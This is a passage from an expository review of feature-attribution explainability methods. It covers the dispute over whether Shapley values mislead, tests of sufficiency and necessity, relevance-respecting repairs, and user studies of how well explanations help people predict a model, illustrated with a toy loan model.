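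### Keeping only the top-ranked features

Many people turn SHAP scores into a set by taking the few highest-scoring features, but this can go wrong. In the "very good" review, the two top-ranked words, "good" and "nice", give an output of only 0.7, while "very" and "good" give the full 0.9.

In 2021, Watson and colleagues tested sets of SHAP's top-ranked features on 50 applicants from the German credit data and 25 emails from a spam collection. For each set size from one to nine, they held these features at their actual values, drew the others from the data, and measured sufficiency, or how often the decision stayed the same. They compared each set with the best one of the same size from LENS, their own method. The LENS sets had higher sufficiency at every size on both datasets, and Watson and colleagues concluded that they were more informative.

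This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. LENS selects sets by the same sufficiency score that the comparison used, and it can check every set of a given size, so SHAP could at best have tied, apart from sampling error. The experiment shows that SHAP's top features are often not the most sufficient set of their size, but it can't show whether people learn more from the LENS sets.

For applicant A, SHAP would have tied, because no single feature is more sufficient than savings and no pair is more sufficient than savings and income. A's ranking also gets the best possible comprehensiveness for one feature and for two. Researchers still test rankings this way, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) uses the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores as Hase and colleagues.

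### Changing or fixing one ranked feature

A stricter test searches for counterfactual examples, which are specific inputs that receive a different decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to the feature rankings from SHAP and LIME. It measures how necessary a feature is by how often a search program finds a different decision when it can change only that feature. The sufficiency score is how much the program's success rate drops when that feature is fixed and all others can change, compared with when every feature can change.

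They used 200 inputs from each of three datasets about income and credit, and asked for one to eight counterfactual examples per input. One of the two search programs, DiCE, is designed to find examples that differ from one another.

| Dataset | Changing only a top-ranked feature | Fixing a top-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|
| German-Credit, 20 features | never above 50% success, often below 30% | sufficiency near 0 |
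| Adult-Income, 8 features | mostly low, but less so than on German-Credit | sufficiency near 0 |
| LendingClub, 8 features | nearly 100% for LIME's top feature when one example is enough | sufficiency below 20% with DiCE |

Results were better on LendingClub because one feature dominates, the lender's grade for each loan, which already combines several risk factors. LIME ranked this grade first for 98% of inputs, and SHAP ranked it first for 73%.

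Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. Some of the low scores result from the test itself. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing only the grade can produce at most six different examples, and a request for eight must partly fail. On German-Credit, changing the features outside the top three succeeded almost every time, but the program then had 17 features to change instead of one. It also succeeded more often when it could change all of the top three than when it could change only one, though it still failed for some inputs when it had to find several examples.

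The sufficiency test is also much stricter than the one Watson and colleagues used, because a feature fails it if there is a single exception. None of applicant A's features, including savings, would pass it alone. A sufficiency score near zero on real data therefore shows that one feature rarely guarantees a decision, which is unsurprising with 8 or 20 features.

The order of the features did better than their absolute scores. A higher rank usually meant higher necessity, and the only exception was the feature that LIME ranked second on Adult-Income, typically education. Mothilal and colleagues also give a small example in which the order is right but the scores mislead. A model outputs 1 when

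0.45 × feature 1 + 0.1 × feature 2 ≥ 0.5,

where both features lie between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 1). Lowering feature 1 to 0.88 changes the output, but so does lowering feature 2 to 0.49. Both features are necessary. If replacement values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the Shapley values are about 0.68 and 0.29, and a reader could easily take the second feature for a minor one.

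A second experiment ranked features by how often they changed in the counterfactual examples. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's ranking scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two for 98% of the inputs. For a model that predicted hospital admission from more than 200 features, DiCE ranked the triage measurements first, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP the demographic features.

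### Newer tests

In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) applied a modified version of the test to oil and gas exploration. Their classifiers use a table of geological ratings to predict whether a drilling site will contain oil or gas. Finding counterfactual examples with DiCE is slow and difficult when there are many features and little data, so they changed feature values directly. They measured a feature's necessity as the share of changes to it that reversed the prediction. To measure its sufficiency, they copied its value into sites with the opposite prediction and counted how often the prediction switched. If A's values were copied one at a time into the loan model's four rejected applicants, high savings would get two of them approved, high income two, and self-employment one.

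Chowdhury and colleagues expected sufficiency and necessity scores to fall from the first-ranked feature to the second and third. With SHAP's rankings, sufficiency followed this pattern reasonably well for all four classifiers, but for two of them the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first. With LIME's rankings, necessity also failed to follow the pattern for the same two classifiers. SHAP's better results for sufficiency are consistent with the proof that Shapley values average gains in sufficiency.

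However, the evidence is limited. The two failures are not independent, because one of the failed classifiers combines the votes of the other three and gives five of the seven votes to the other failed classifier. The data cover a few hundred sites at most, with 101 in the test set. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged each feature's scores over the whole dataset before comparing ranks, so a feature that was decisive for one site could still count as unnecessary.

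*GradCFA* (2026) reports a better result for scores that come from the counterfactual search itself. The method ranks features by their role in generating counterfactual examples, then fixes the top ones and searches again. On fetal health data, the search failed when either of the top two features was fixed. On obesity data, fixing the second-ranked feature, the person's means of transport, only made the search less successful. The fetal health features come close to passing the sufficiency test that SHAP's top features failed in 2020, but the data and search program were different. A failed search also doesn't prove that no counterfactual example exists.

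## The dispute over whether Shapley scores mislead

Applicant A's self-employment has a Shapley value of zero, yet it belongs to one of A's two minimal sufficient subsets. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, treat such a result as a fault in the method. They argue that a measure of importance should give a feature zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient subset. Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero score to an irrelevant one. Their first example is this loan model without the feature names.

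### A score for an irrelevant feature

The model approves applicant B, who is self-employed and has high savings but a low income, (1, 1, 0). The only minimal sufficient subset is {1, 2}, so income is irrelevant. But if the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, B's Shapley values are 1/4 for self-employment, 3/8 for savings and −1/8 for income.

Income gets its score from the three orders in which it precedes employment. In each, fixing B's low income lowers the restricted prediction by 1/4. In the other three orders, B's self-employment is already fixed, so the model no longer uses income, and fixing income does not change the prediction. The average over all six orders is −1/8. Huang and Marques-Silva use the mirror image of this case, the rejected applicant (1, 0, 1), whose high income is irrelevant but gets a score of +1/8.

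These values are exact, so they contain no error from the sampling in the SHAP software, which is a separate problem. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's scores with the exact values on 3,200 inputs to models trained on six public datasets. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of inputs. For about 30%, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. A pair counts as wrong even if its two scores are almost equal, so some of these errors would make little difference to a reader.

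### Seven kinds of failure

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) defines seven kinds of failure and counts them in every model with four yes/no features, except the two that give the same answer for every input. There are 65,534 such models with 16 inputs each, or about 1.05 million decisions. In the table, "larger" means further from zero.

| Failure | Models with at least one case | Cases per 100 decisions |
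|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score and a relevant one has zero | 4.0% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.9% | 0.2 |
| An irrelevant and a relevant feature have scores with the same sign | 55.0% | 10.5 |
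| The same, and the irrelevant feature's score is larger | 11.7% | 1.1 |

The percentage of models with failures makes the failures look more common than they are, because a model is counted even if it has a failure on only one of 16 inputs. Irrelevant features usually get a nonzero score, but they outrank a relevant feature in at most about one decision in ten.

In one of the worst cases, a model outputs 1 if and only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), it outputs 0. The only minimal sufficient subset is {2, 3, 4}, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley score is 0.17, while the three relevant features get −0.12 each. Fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, because the model never outputs 1 when feature 1 is 1.

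Marques-Silva and Huang reject one possible defence of the scores, that the positive sign marks feature 1 as evidence against the output 0, because feature 1 is not needed either to keep the output or to change it. The last two rows of the table also count against this defence, because the signs there agree. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a simple example in which a model outputs 1 if feature 1 is present along with at least one of features 2 and 3. The model outputs 0 for the input (0, 0, 1), and the absence of feature 1 alone guarantees this. The absence of feature 2 is irrelevant but still gets a score of −0.04, with the same sign as the −0.42 for feature 1.

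The same work proves that such failures aren't limited to small models. A relevant feature with a score of zero can be built from any yes/no rule by copying the rule onto a second set of features and adding a switch that determines which copy decides. The effects of the switch cancel out if an input has the same values in both sets and the rule approves it. The loan model is the smallest example, with employment as the switch between a copy that approves on high savings and one that approves on high income.

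This construction works for any odd number of features from three up, but it shows little about how common the failure is. With five features, it guarantees at least 14 models with the failure out of about 4.3 billion. Huang and Marques-Silva call their lower bounds "fairly loose".

### Trained models and published trees

Random yes/no functions may not resemble the models that people use, so in their first report Huang and Marques-Silva also tested the models they had trained on the six public datasets. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3.1% and 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset. No relevant feature got a score of zero. All six datasets are artificial logic problems. The highest rate was on mux6, which is similar to the loan model but larger. In mux6, two features select which of four others decides the output.

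In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two decision trees from earlier publications, one that diagnoses meningitis and one that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in Shapley score for 151 of 768 inputs (20%) to the first tree and 82 of 486 inputs (17%) to the second. In five decision diagrams, which are like trees whose branches can rejoin, the share of such inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

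The 768 and 486 inputs are all possible combinations of answers, each counted once. Real patients have some combinations of symptoms far more often than others, so the share of misleading rankings in a clinic could be higher or lower.

One combination describes a patient over five years old who lives in a rural area and has neither vomiting nor petechiae, small spots of bleeding under the skin. Being over five, together with either the rural home or the lack of vomiting, is enough for the tree's decision. The absence of petechiae is irrelevant, but its score of −0.14 is about three times as large in magnitude as the 0.04 each for the rural home and the lack of vomiting. The score is negative because petechiae alone would guarantee the same decision for any patient, so their absence rules out one way of reaching it.

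Other examples in the same report depend on treating class labels as quantities. One model assigns class 1 whenever feature 1 is present. Otherwise, it assigns class 3 if feature 3 is present, class 2 if only feature 2 is, and class 0 if neither is. For the input (1, 0, 0), feature 1 alone guarantees class 1, yet its Shapley score is −0.04, while the irrelevant features 2 and 3 get −0.17 and −0.29. These scores count class 3 as three times class 1. If the class numbers are only names, it makes more sense to count the original class as 1 and every other class as 0. Feature 1 then gets 1/2 and the others get zero, as the critics want. This recoding doesn't help with the loan model, whose scores for A and B already measure how often the decision stays the same.

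### What the score for low income gets right

B's income score of −1/8 correctly measures the effect of learning B's income when other information is incomplete. If a lender knows nothing else about an applicant, learning that the income is low cuts the chance of approval from 1/2 to 1/4. If the lender already knows that savings are high, it cuts the chance from 3/4 to 1/2. Income stops mattering only once the lender knows that B is self-employed. Relevance doesn't reflect the two drops because it depends only on which sets of features guarantee the decision.

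B's low income also matters in practice. If B took a salaried job and nothing else changed, the model would reject the application, whereas A could take the same job and still be approved because A's income is high. B's low income is therefore why self-employment is a necessary feature for B but not for A, even though income is itself irrelevant to B's approval. A lender who told B that income had no bearing on the decision would omit B's dependence on staying self-employed.

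Using relevance as the standard is also a choice, and relevance is a crude measure of importance. A feature counts as relevant even if it appears in only one of a million minimal sufficient subsets, or if it matters only for combinations of values that almost never occur.

Huang and Marques-Silva answer several objections of this kind, some of which readers had raised against their earlier reports. One objection is that scores and relevance measure different things. They reply that scores will mislead people if they give zero to a feature that decides the outcome and the largest value to one that plays no part in it. They also cite the original case for the scores, in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko claimed in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero and that any effect a feature might have shows up in the scores. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that Štrumbelj and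 Kononenko didn't formally define "influence" or "effect", and they rely on the ordinary meanings.

On that reading, applicant A is a good counterexample to the second claim, because the zero score for self-employment hides two effects that cancel out. Applicant B is a weaker counterexample to the first claim, because a low income does affect how likely the model is to approve an applicant when little else is known about them.

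Huang and Marques-Silva's argument from adversarial examples gives someone who doubts that relevance is the right standard no new reason to accept it. An adversarial example is an altered input that gets a different decision. They prove that if the set of changed features is minimal, it contains no irrelevant feature. But such a set is a minimal contrastive set, and the duality between contrastive and sufficient sets already implies that irrelevant features appear in no minimal set of either kind.

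Another objection is that Huang and Marques-Silva tested only one definition of Shapley values. Some versions replace missing features with fixed values instead of averaging over many. Huang and Marques-Silva report that their first experiments with such versions produced far more failures on yes/no models, but they give no figures.

The critique had a mixed reception. In 2023, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, whose authors encourage readers to look at the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, published a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* in 2024.

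### Objections that don't depend on relevance

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues criticized Shapley values in 2020 without using minimal sufficient subsets. They argued that filling in missing features causes problems whether their values are drawn conditional on the known features or from the whole population, and that trying to avoid these problems requires assumptions about which features cause which.

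Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) for methods that satisfy the efficiency and linearity axioms, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the class of possible models is rich enough, someone who sees only these scores may do no better than random guessing on some questions about how the model responds when a feature changes.

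The loan model is a small example of how scores can lose this information. Suppose the application also asked for a phone number that the model ignored. The phone number and A's self-employment would both score zero. But changing A's employment together with income reverses the approval, while the phone number can never contribute to a reversal. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question first, then running the model on suitable inputs to answer it.

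### Scores that respect relevance

One repair keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value assigned to each set of features. A set gets 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, so a feature gains credit only in the orders where adding it makes the set sufficient. For applicant A, savings does this in four of the six orders, and employment and income in one each, so savings scores 2/3 and the other two score 1/6 each. For B, the set becomes sufficient when the later of employment and savings is added, so each scores 1/2 and income scores 0.

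These scores satisfy the critics' rule for every decision. Adding a feature never destroys a guarantee, so no negative gains cancel the positive ones. A relevant feature completes a guarantee when it is added to the other members of a minimal sufficient subset. Conversely, if a feature completes a guarantee, the resulting set contains a minimal sufficient subset that includes the feature, so the feature is relevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, develops corrected scores of this kind.

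Another repair computes scores directly from the list of minimal sufficient subsets. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey score a feature by the share of these subsets that contain it and call the result formal feature attribution. In their first report, Huang and Marques-Silva had suggested a similar count that gives smaller subsets more weight. For example, one can divide one point equally among the features in each subset, then average each feature's points over all the subsets.

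| Score | A: employment, savings, income | B: employment, savings, income |
|---|---|---|
| Original Shapley values | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/4, 3/8, −1/8 |
| Shapley values of sufficiency | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Share of minimal sufficient subsets | 1/2, 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Share weighted by size | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2024), Biradar and colleagues approach the choice through axioms, characterizing each of three scores by its own list of properties. Two come from measures of voting power and correspond to the plain count and the count weighted by size. The third, based on a measure of causal responsibility, is one divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient subset that contains the feature. It gives all three of A's features 1/2, so it doesn't show that savings are the only necessary feature.

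All these scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features, but they can rank the relevant ones very differently. A second patient from the meningitis tree makes this clear. The patient has petechiae, a stiff neck, seizures and a headache but no vomiting, is over five and lives in a city. According to Huang and Marques-Silva, this case has four minimal sufficient subsets:

- petechiae alone;
- over five and a stiff neck;
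- over five and no vomiting;
- over five, city, seizures and headache.

They also give the original Shapley values. The other scores in the table follow from the four subsets.

| Feature | Original Shapley value | Shapley value of sufficiency | Share of subsets | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petechiae | 0.137 | 0.574 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Over five | 0.117 | 0.257 | 3/4 | 5/16 |
| Stiff neck | 0.012 | 0.074 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
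| No vomiting | 0.012 | 0.074 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Seizures | 0.002 | 0.007 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Headache | 0.002 | 0.007 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| City | 0 | 0.007 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| No coma | −0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Male | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Respecting relevance is not enough to make a ranking sensible. The original values break the critics' rule, because living in a city is relevant and scores zero, while two irrelevant features get nonzero scores. But the violations are tiny, and the original values rank petechiae first, which is reasonable for a symptom that guarantees the decision by itself. The plain share follows the rule, yet it ranks age first and gives petechiae the same score as a headache. Even the share weighted by size ranks age above petechiae.

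The repaired scores also discard information that the original values contain. They are never negative, so they can't show that B's low income counted against approval. The Shapley values of sufficiency give A's employment and income equal scores, although only income makes approval more likely on average. A set of features that leads to the decision in all but one case in a million gets a value of zero, the same as a set that has no bearing on the decision.

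### What the repairs cost

A score that respects relevance can be much harder to compute than the original Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva show this for deterministic decomposable circuits, a class of yes/no models that can represent decision trees efficiently. For these circuits, an algorithm can compute the original Shapley values in polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete.

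Computing a score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features, as the critics' rule requires, would reveal which features are relevant. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such a score for all these circuits, and any score that is always quick to compute on them must break the rule for some decisions. This applies to every possible repair.

Decision trees are easier because an algorithm can list all their minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time. Huang and Marques-Silva suggest basing the score on those sets instead, which still gives zero to exactly the irrelevant features but can change the ranking. For A, savings appear in every minimal sufficient subset, and the other two features each appear in half. A's minimal contrastive sets are {2} and {1, 3}, so each of the three features appears in half of them.

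Listing every minimal sufficient subset is rarely feasible for neural networks, so Yu and colleagues also developed an "anytime" method, which a user can stop early to get an approximate score. That score depends on which subsets the search found before it stopped.

Later work extends the critique to models with numeric outputs, where requiring exactly the same output would be too strict. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) therefore calls a set of features sufficient if holding them fixed keeps the output close to the original, whatever values the other features take. It argues that the failures persist even in models whose output can't change abruptly. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) continue the research on scores and their connection to minimal sufficient subsets.

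### Where the two sides disagree

Critics and defenders of Shapley values can agree on every number for applicants A and B but disagree about which sets of features should count. Shapley's formula counts them all. Marques-Silva and Huang suggest that the scores mislead for this reason, because some sets should not count when explaining a decision.

B's −1/8 comes entirely from sets that leave out employment. If the decision is already made and the whole application is known, a lender seems to have little reason to ignore that B is self-employed. The critics' standard then fits better, and it gives the right answer when an auditor asks whether changing B's income alone could have changed the decision. If the lender instead wants to know how a low income usually affects an applicant's chances, the sets without employment are the ones that matter.

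Whether Shapley scores mislead depends partly on how people read them. B's score of −1/8 misleads a reader who takes it to mean that a higher income would have helped, but not one who reads it as an average over incomplete applications. All four 2023 reports warn that Shapley values will mislead human decision-makers, but none includes a test of how people read the scores.

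## Which kind of explanation helps people predict a model

Experiments can test how much people learn about a model from different kinds of explanation. Participants usually see explanations of some of the model's decisions and then predict its output on new inputs. If they predict better than participants who saw no explanation, or a different kind, they have learned something about the model from the explanation. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation helps people predict a model's output.

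### What a prediction test measures

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for a changed version of the input.

Which kind of explanation helps more can depend on how the test is scored. Suppose participants see that applicant A was approved, along with one of the explanations below, and then predict the decisions for the other seven possible applicants.

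| Explanation of A's approval | Decisions it settles |
|---|---|
| {1, 2} is sufficient | (1, 1, 0) approved |
| {1, 2} and {2, 3} are sufficient | (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) approved |
| {2} and {1, 3} are the minimal contrastive sets | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) rejected; (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) approved |
| Shapley values 0, 3/8, 1/8 | none |

Participants can determine two approvals and two rejections from the contrastive sets. The approvals follow because {1, 3} is minimal, so changing only employment or only income can't flip the decision. The Shapley values don't determine any of the decisions, but participants can still use them to guess. Someone who predicts approval whenever savings are high, because savings have the largest score, gets five of the seven cases right and two wrong. A test that penalizes wrong answers therefore favours the sets, while a test that only counts right answers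 may favour the scores if participants using the sets leave the undetermined cases blank.

Participants may also predict the correct answer instead of the model's answer. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 15 of the 22 participants who saw SHAP explanations predicted a sample's true label, but they often failed to predict what the model would do. Participants who saw LIME explanations noticed the model's errors more often. A test can distinguish predicting the model's answer from predicting the correct one only if it includes enough inputs on which the model is wrong.

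Predicting a model is also different from using it to do a job well. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found no significant effect of SHAP explanations on how well people processed alerts. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, since the 95% interval ran from halving the odds of success to more than doubling them.

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people six kinds of display, including SHAP, LIME and Anchors, and found that for biased models, better comprehension went with lower trust. Less trust may be the right response to a biased model, so a survey that measures only trust could rank the displays in the wrong order.

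### Anchors against LIME

The best-known comparison of sufficient rules with scores is a 2018 user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed both Anchors and LIME. Anchors returns a rule that keeps the decision with high probability, while LIME gives each feature a weight. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For two tabular datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, they predicted a model's decisions on ten new cases before seeing any explanation, ten after seeing one explanation, and ten after seeing two. They also predicted a model's answers to questions about two images. Ribeiro and colleagues told participants to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

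| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | answered 80%, 55% of answers right | answered 89%, 68% right | answered 43%, 100% right |
| Reoffending | answered 64%, 83% right | answered 55%, 98% right | answered 25%, 98% right |
| First image | answered 40%, 62% right | answered 72%, 58% right | answered 32%, 93% right |
| Second image | answered 31%, 68% right | answered 54%, 76% right | answered 27%, 99% right |

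Participants who saw an anchor were rarely wrong. They also took less time, averaging 13 seconds per prediction on the income data compared with 28.5 seconds for LIME. Unlike LIME's weights, an anchor shows which inputs it covers, so participants knew when not to make a prediction.

But participants who saw an anchor gave fewer correct predictions in total. Multiplying the two figures in each cell gives a rough share of all cases that participants predicted correctly. On the income data, this share is 61% with LIME, 43% with an anchor and 44% with no explanation. The share is higher with LIME than with a single anchor on all four tasks. On the reoffending data, participants predicted about 53% of cases correctly before seeing any explanation and only 24% after seeing an anchor, because they answered much less often.

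The study therefore supports using anchors when a wrong prediction would be harmful and "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. It doesn't show what participants would have predicted if they had to answer every time. The samples were also small, with each figure for the two tables based on about 13 people.

Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to do better with LIME but were more precise with anchors, so asking people which explanation helps them is not a reliable substitute for testing them.

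### Contrastive explanations

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, tested explanations of GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next word of a text. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "themselves" and "herself", and guessed which one GPT-2 gave the higher probability. Each student judged ten word pairs, and each pair came with either no explanation or one of four kinds, chosen at random. Ordinary explanations scored how much each earlier word supported GPT-2's choice, and contrastive explanations scored how much it supported that choice over the alternative. Yin and Neubig computed each type of score in two ways, from the model's sensitivity to each word and from the effect of erasing it.

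| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Sensitivity, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Sensitivity, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The students made 4,000 predictions, half of them on sentences where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word. They did about as well as a coin toss on those sentences in every condition.

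Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations did significantly better than ordinary ones, after allowing for differences between students and between word pairs. But the advantage is only about 1.5 points, or 12 to 13 answers out of 800. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, so chance alone could easily produce this gap. The students also saw the explanation while predicting, so the experiment doesn't show whether they learned anything they could apply to new sentences.

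In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) developed a method that identifies a minimal part of the input that is enough to produce a decision, and a minimal set of absent features that would change the decision if they were present. They compare this to medical reasoning, where a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Similarly, a network may recognize a handwritten 3 partly because the image lacks a short line that would have made it a 5.

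Dhurandhar and colleagues applied the method to handwritten digits, possibly fraudulent invoices, and brain scans, and report that experts found the explanations easy to understand and evaluate. Finding an explanation easy to understand is not the same as predicting the model better with it.

These three works do not fully support the claim Bassan and colleagues cite them for, that sufficient and contrastive explanations improve human prediction more than additive scores do. Only the Anchors study compares sufficient rules with additive scores, and it used LIME rather than Shapley values. Yin and Neubig compare two kinds of score, neither of which is a contrastive set in the sense used here.

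### Rules against weights in 2026

In a much larger experiment, no kind of explanation was best overall. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, recruited 340 people online to predict the outputs of neural networks that classified wines or mushrooms from six features. Participants saw a small decision tree, a table of weights to multiply by the feature values, or a mixture of the two. Each explanation approximated the whole model and agreed with it on 90% of the inputs in the test.

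For mushrooms, participants who could see the tree while predicting got 78.7% of the model's decisions right, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. For wines, participants predicting from memory got 72.3% right if they had studied the weights and 63.9% if they had studied the tree. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better on mushrooms because the mushroom model was less linear and its tree slightly smaller.

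Participants also had to change one feature to flip the model's decision. Rawshan and colleagues had described rules as more useful for this, because a rule shows the threshold at which the decision changes. On the wine data, however, participants succeeded more often with weights (43.6%) than with rules (26.8%). One likely reason is that the tree's thresholds were not the model's own, so crossing one often left the decision unchanged. An exact contrastive set would avoid this problem, although people might still choose the wrong change.

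Both results apply only to people who understood the explanations well enough to pass a short comprehension check. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed it.

In a preliminary study, 24 students thought aloud while using the explanations. Some multiplied weights by feature values and added up the results. Others looked only at the weights' signs and judged by eye whether each feature value was high or low. These were weights for a whole model rather than Shapley values for one decision, but people may read both the same way. If so, a wrong sign could mislead them more than an inaccurate size. This matters because some irrelevant features have Shapley scores with the same sign as those of relevant ones.

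### Explanations that language models write

Few recent studies compare sufficient sets, contrastive sets and Shapley values directly. Researchers who study language models have turned to explanations that the models write themselves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares how much a statement of which input features mattered and a free-form rationale help predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests how well people and language models predict a model's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanation of the first answer. Neither study shows whether a sufficient set would help more than a Shapley value.

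*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested whether a written narrative adds anything to SHAP values. A "judge", which in such research is often a language model, had to predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same after changes to its three most influential features. The judge was right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% of the time with the narrative added, but the difference was not significant. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and always answering "higher" would have been right 47% of the time, because 28 of the 60 forecasts rose.

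### Do people assign credit as Shapley values do?

Lundberg and Lee (2017) supported Shapley values with a different kind of experiment in *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*. They told people how a simple model works, asked them to divide the credit for its output, and checked which explanation method gave the same division.

In one story, three men together earn a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. The first answers five, the second four and the third none, so they earn $5. The most common division among 52 participants was $3 for the first man, $2 for the second and nothing for the third, which matches the Shapley values. People might choose this division because either of the first two men could have earned the first $4, so they share it equally, and only the first man could have earned the last dollar.

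The second story was about a sickness score, which is 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both together, and 0 for neither. Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to explain a score of 2. Each symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or an earlier method called DeepLIFT.

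Camburu and colleagues objected that Lundberg and Lee presented the division of the $5 as the only correct explanation, and reported neither the number of participants nor their instructions. They were wrong about the number of participants, which a figure caption gives as 30 and 52. Their point about instructions is stronger, since the main text says only that participants heard a short story and assigned credit. Camburu and colleagues also write that all participants gave the same answer, but the caption reports only the most common answer. It doesn't state how many people gave that answer, and they may not have been a majority.

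The wording of the task may matter more than the sample size, because Shapley's formula was designed to divide shared earnings. If asked why the men earned $5, a person might reply that the first man answered five questions, which names the minimal sufficient subset. Participants had to give numbers, so they couldn't answer with a set. They also knew how the model worked, unlike the people who normally need an explanation.

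A follow-up in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) has the same limits. In it, 33 people on Amazon's crowdwork site divided credit among fever, cough and headache in three cases for each of four simple rules. Shapley values matched their answers, while Saabas, another scoring method for trees, differed in several cases. These experiments are evidence that people find Shapley values a natural way to share credit, but they don't test whether the values help anyone predict an unfamiliar model.

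### Is a shorter explanation better?

Bassan and colleagues call it a "well-established principle" that smaller sufficient and contrastive explanations are easier to interpret, but most of the works they cite in support are about algorithms. Ribeiro and colleagues did test people. However, they kept the two kinds of explanation similar in length, with at most five terms in each, so their study can't separate the effect of length from the effect of format. They also cite a 2016 finding by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec that short, separate rules are easier to interpret than decision lists or trees, but those formats differ in structure as well as length.

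Rawshan and colleagues varied the size of their explanations. Some participants saw a tree with two levels of questions or a table with three nonzero weights, and others saw a tree with three levels or a table with six nonzero weights. Size had no significant effect on how well they predicted the model or changed its decision. This is evidence against a large effect in that range, but all these explanations were short. We can infer little from this result about how a sufficient set of 5 features compares with one of 50, let alone one of 548 pixels.

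With yes/no features, a shorter exact sufficient set also guarantees the decision for more inputs, so a reader who uses it correctly can predict more decisions. That advantage disappears if the reader can't make sense of the features. For example, Feng and colleagues cut questions down to two or three words, and people could seldom answer the shortened versions.

### One minimal subset or several

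A second minimal subset for the same decision gives readers more information but also more to remember and combine. For applicant A, {2, 3} corrects the impression that self-employment was needed, but a reader who doesn't realize that the two subsets are alternatives might conclude that A needed all three features.

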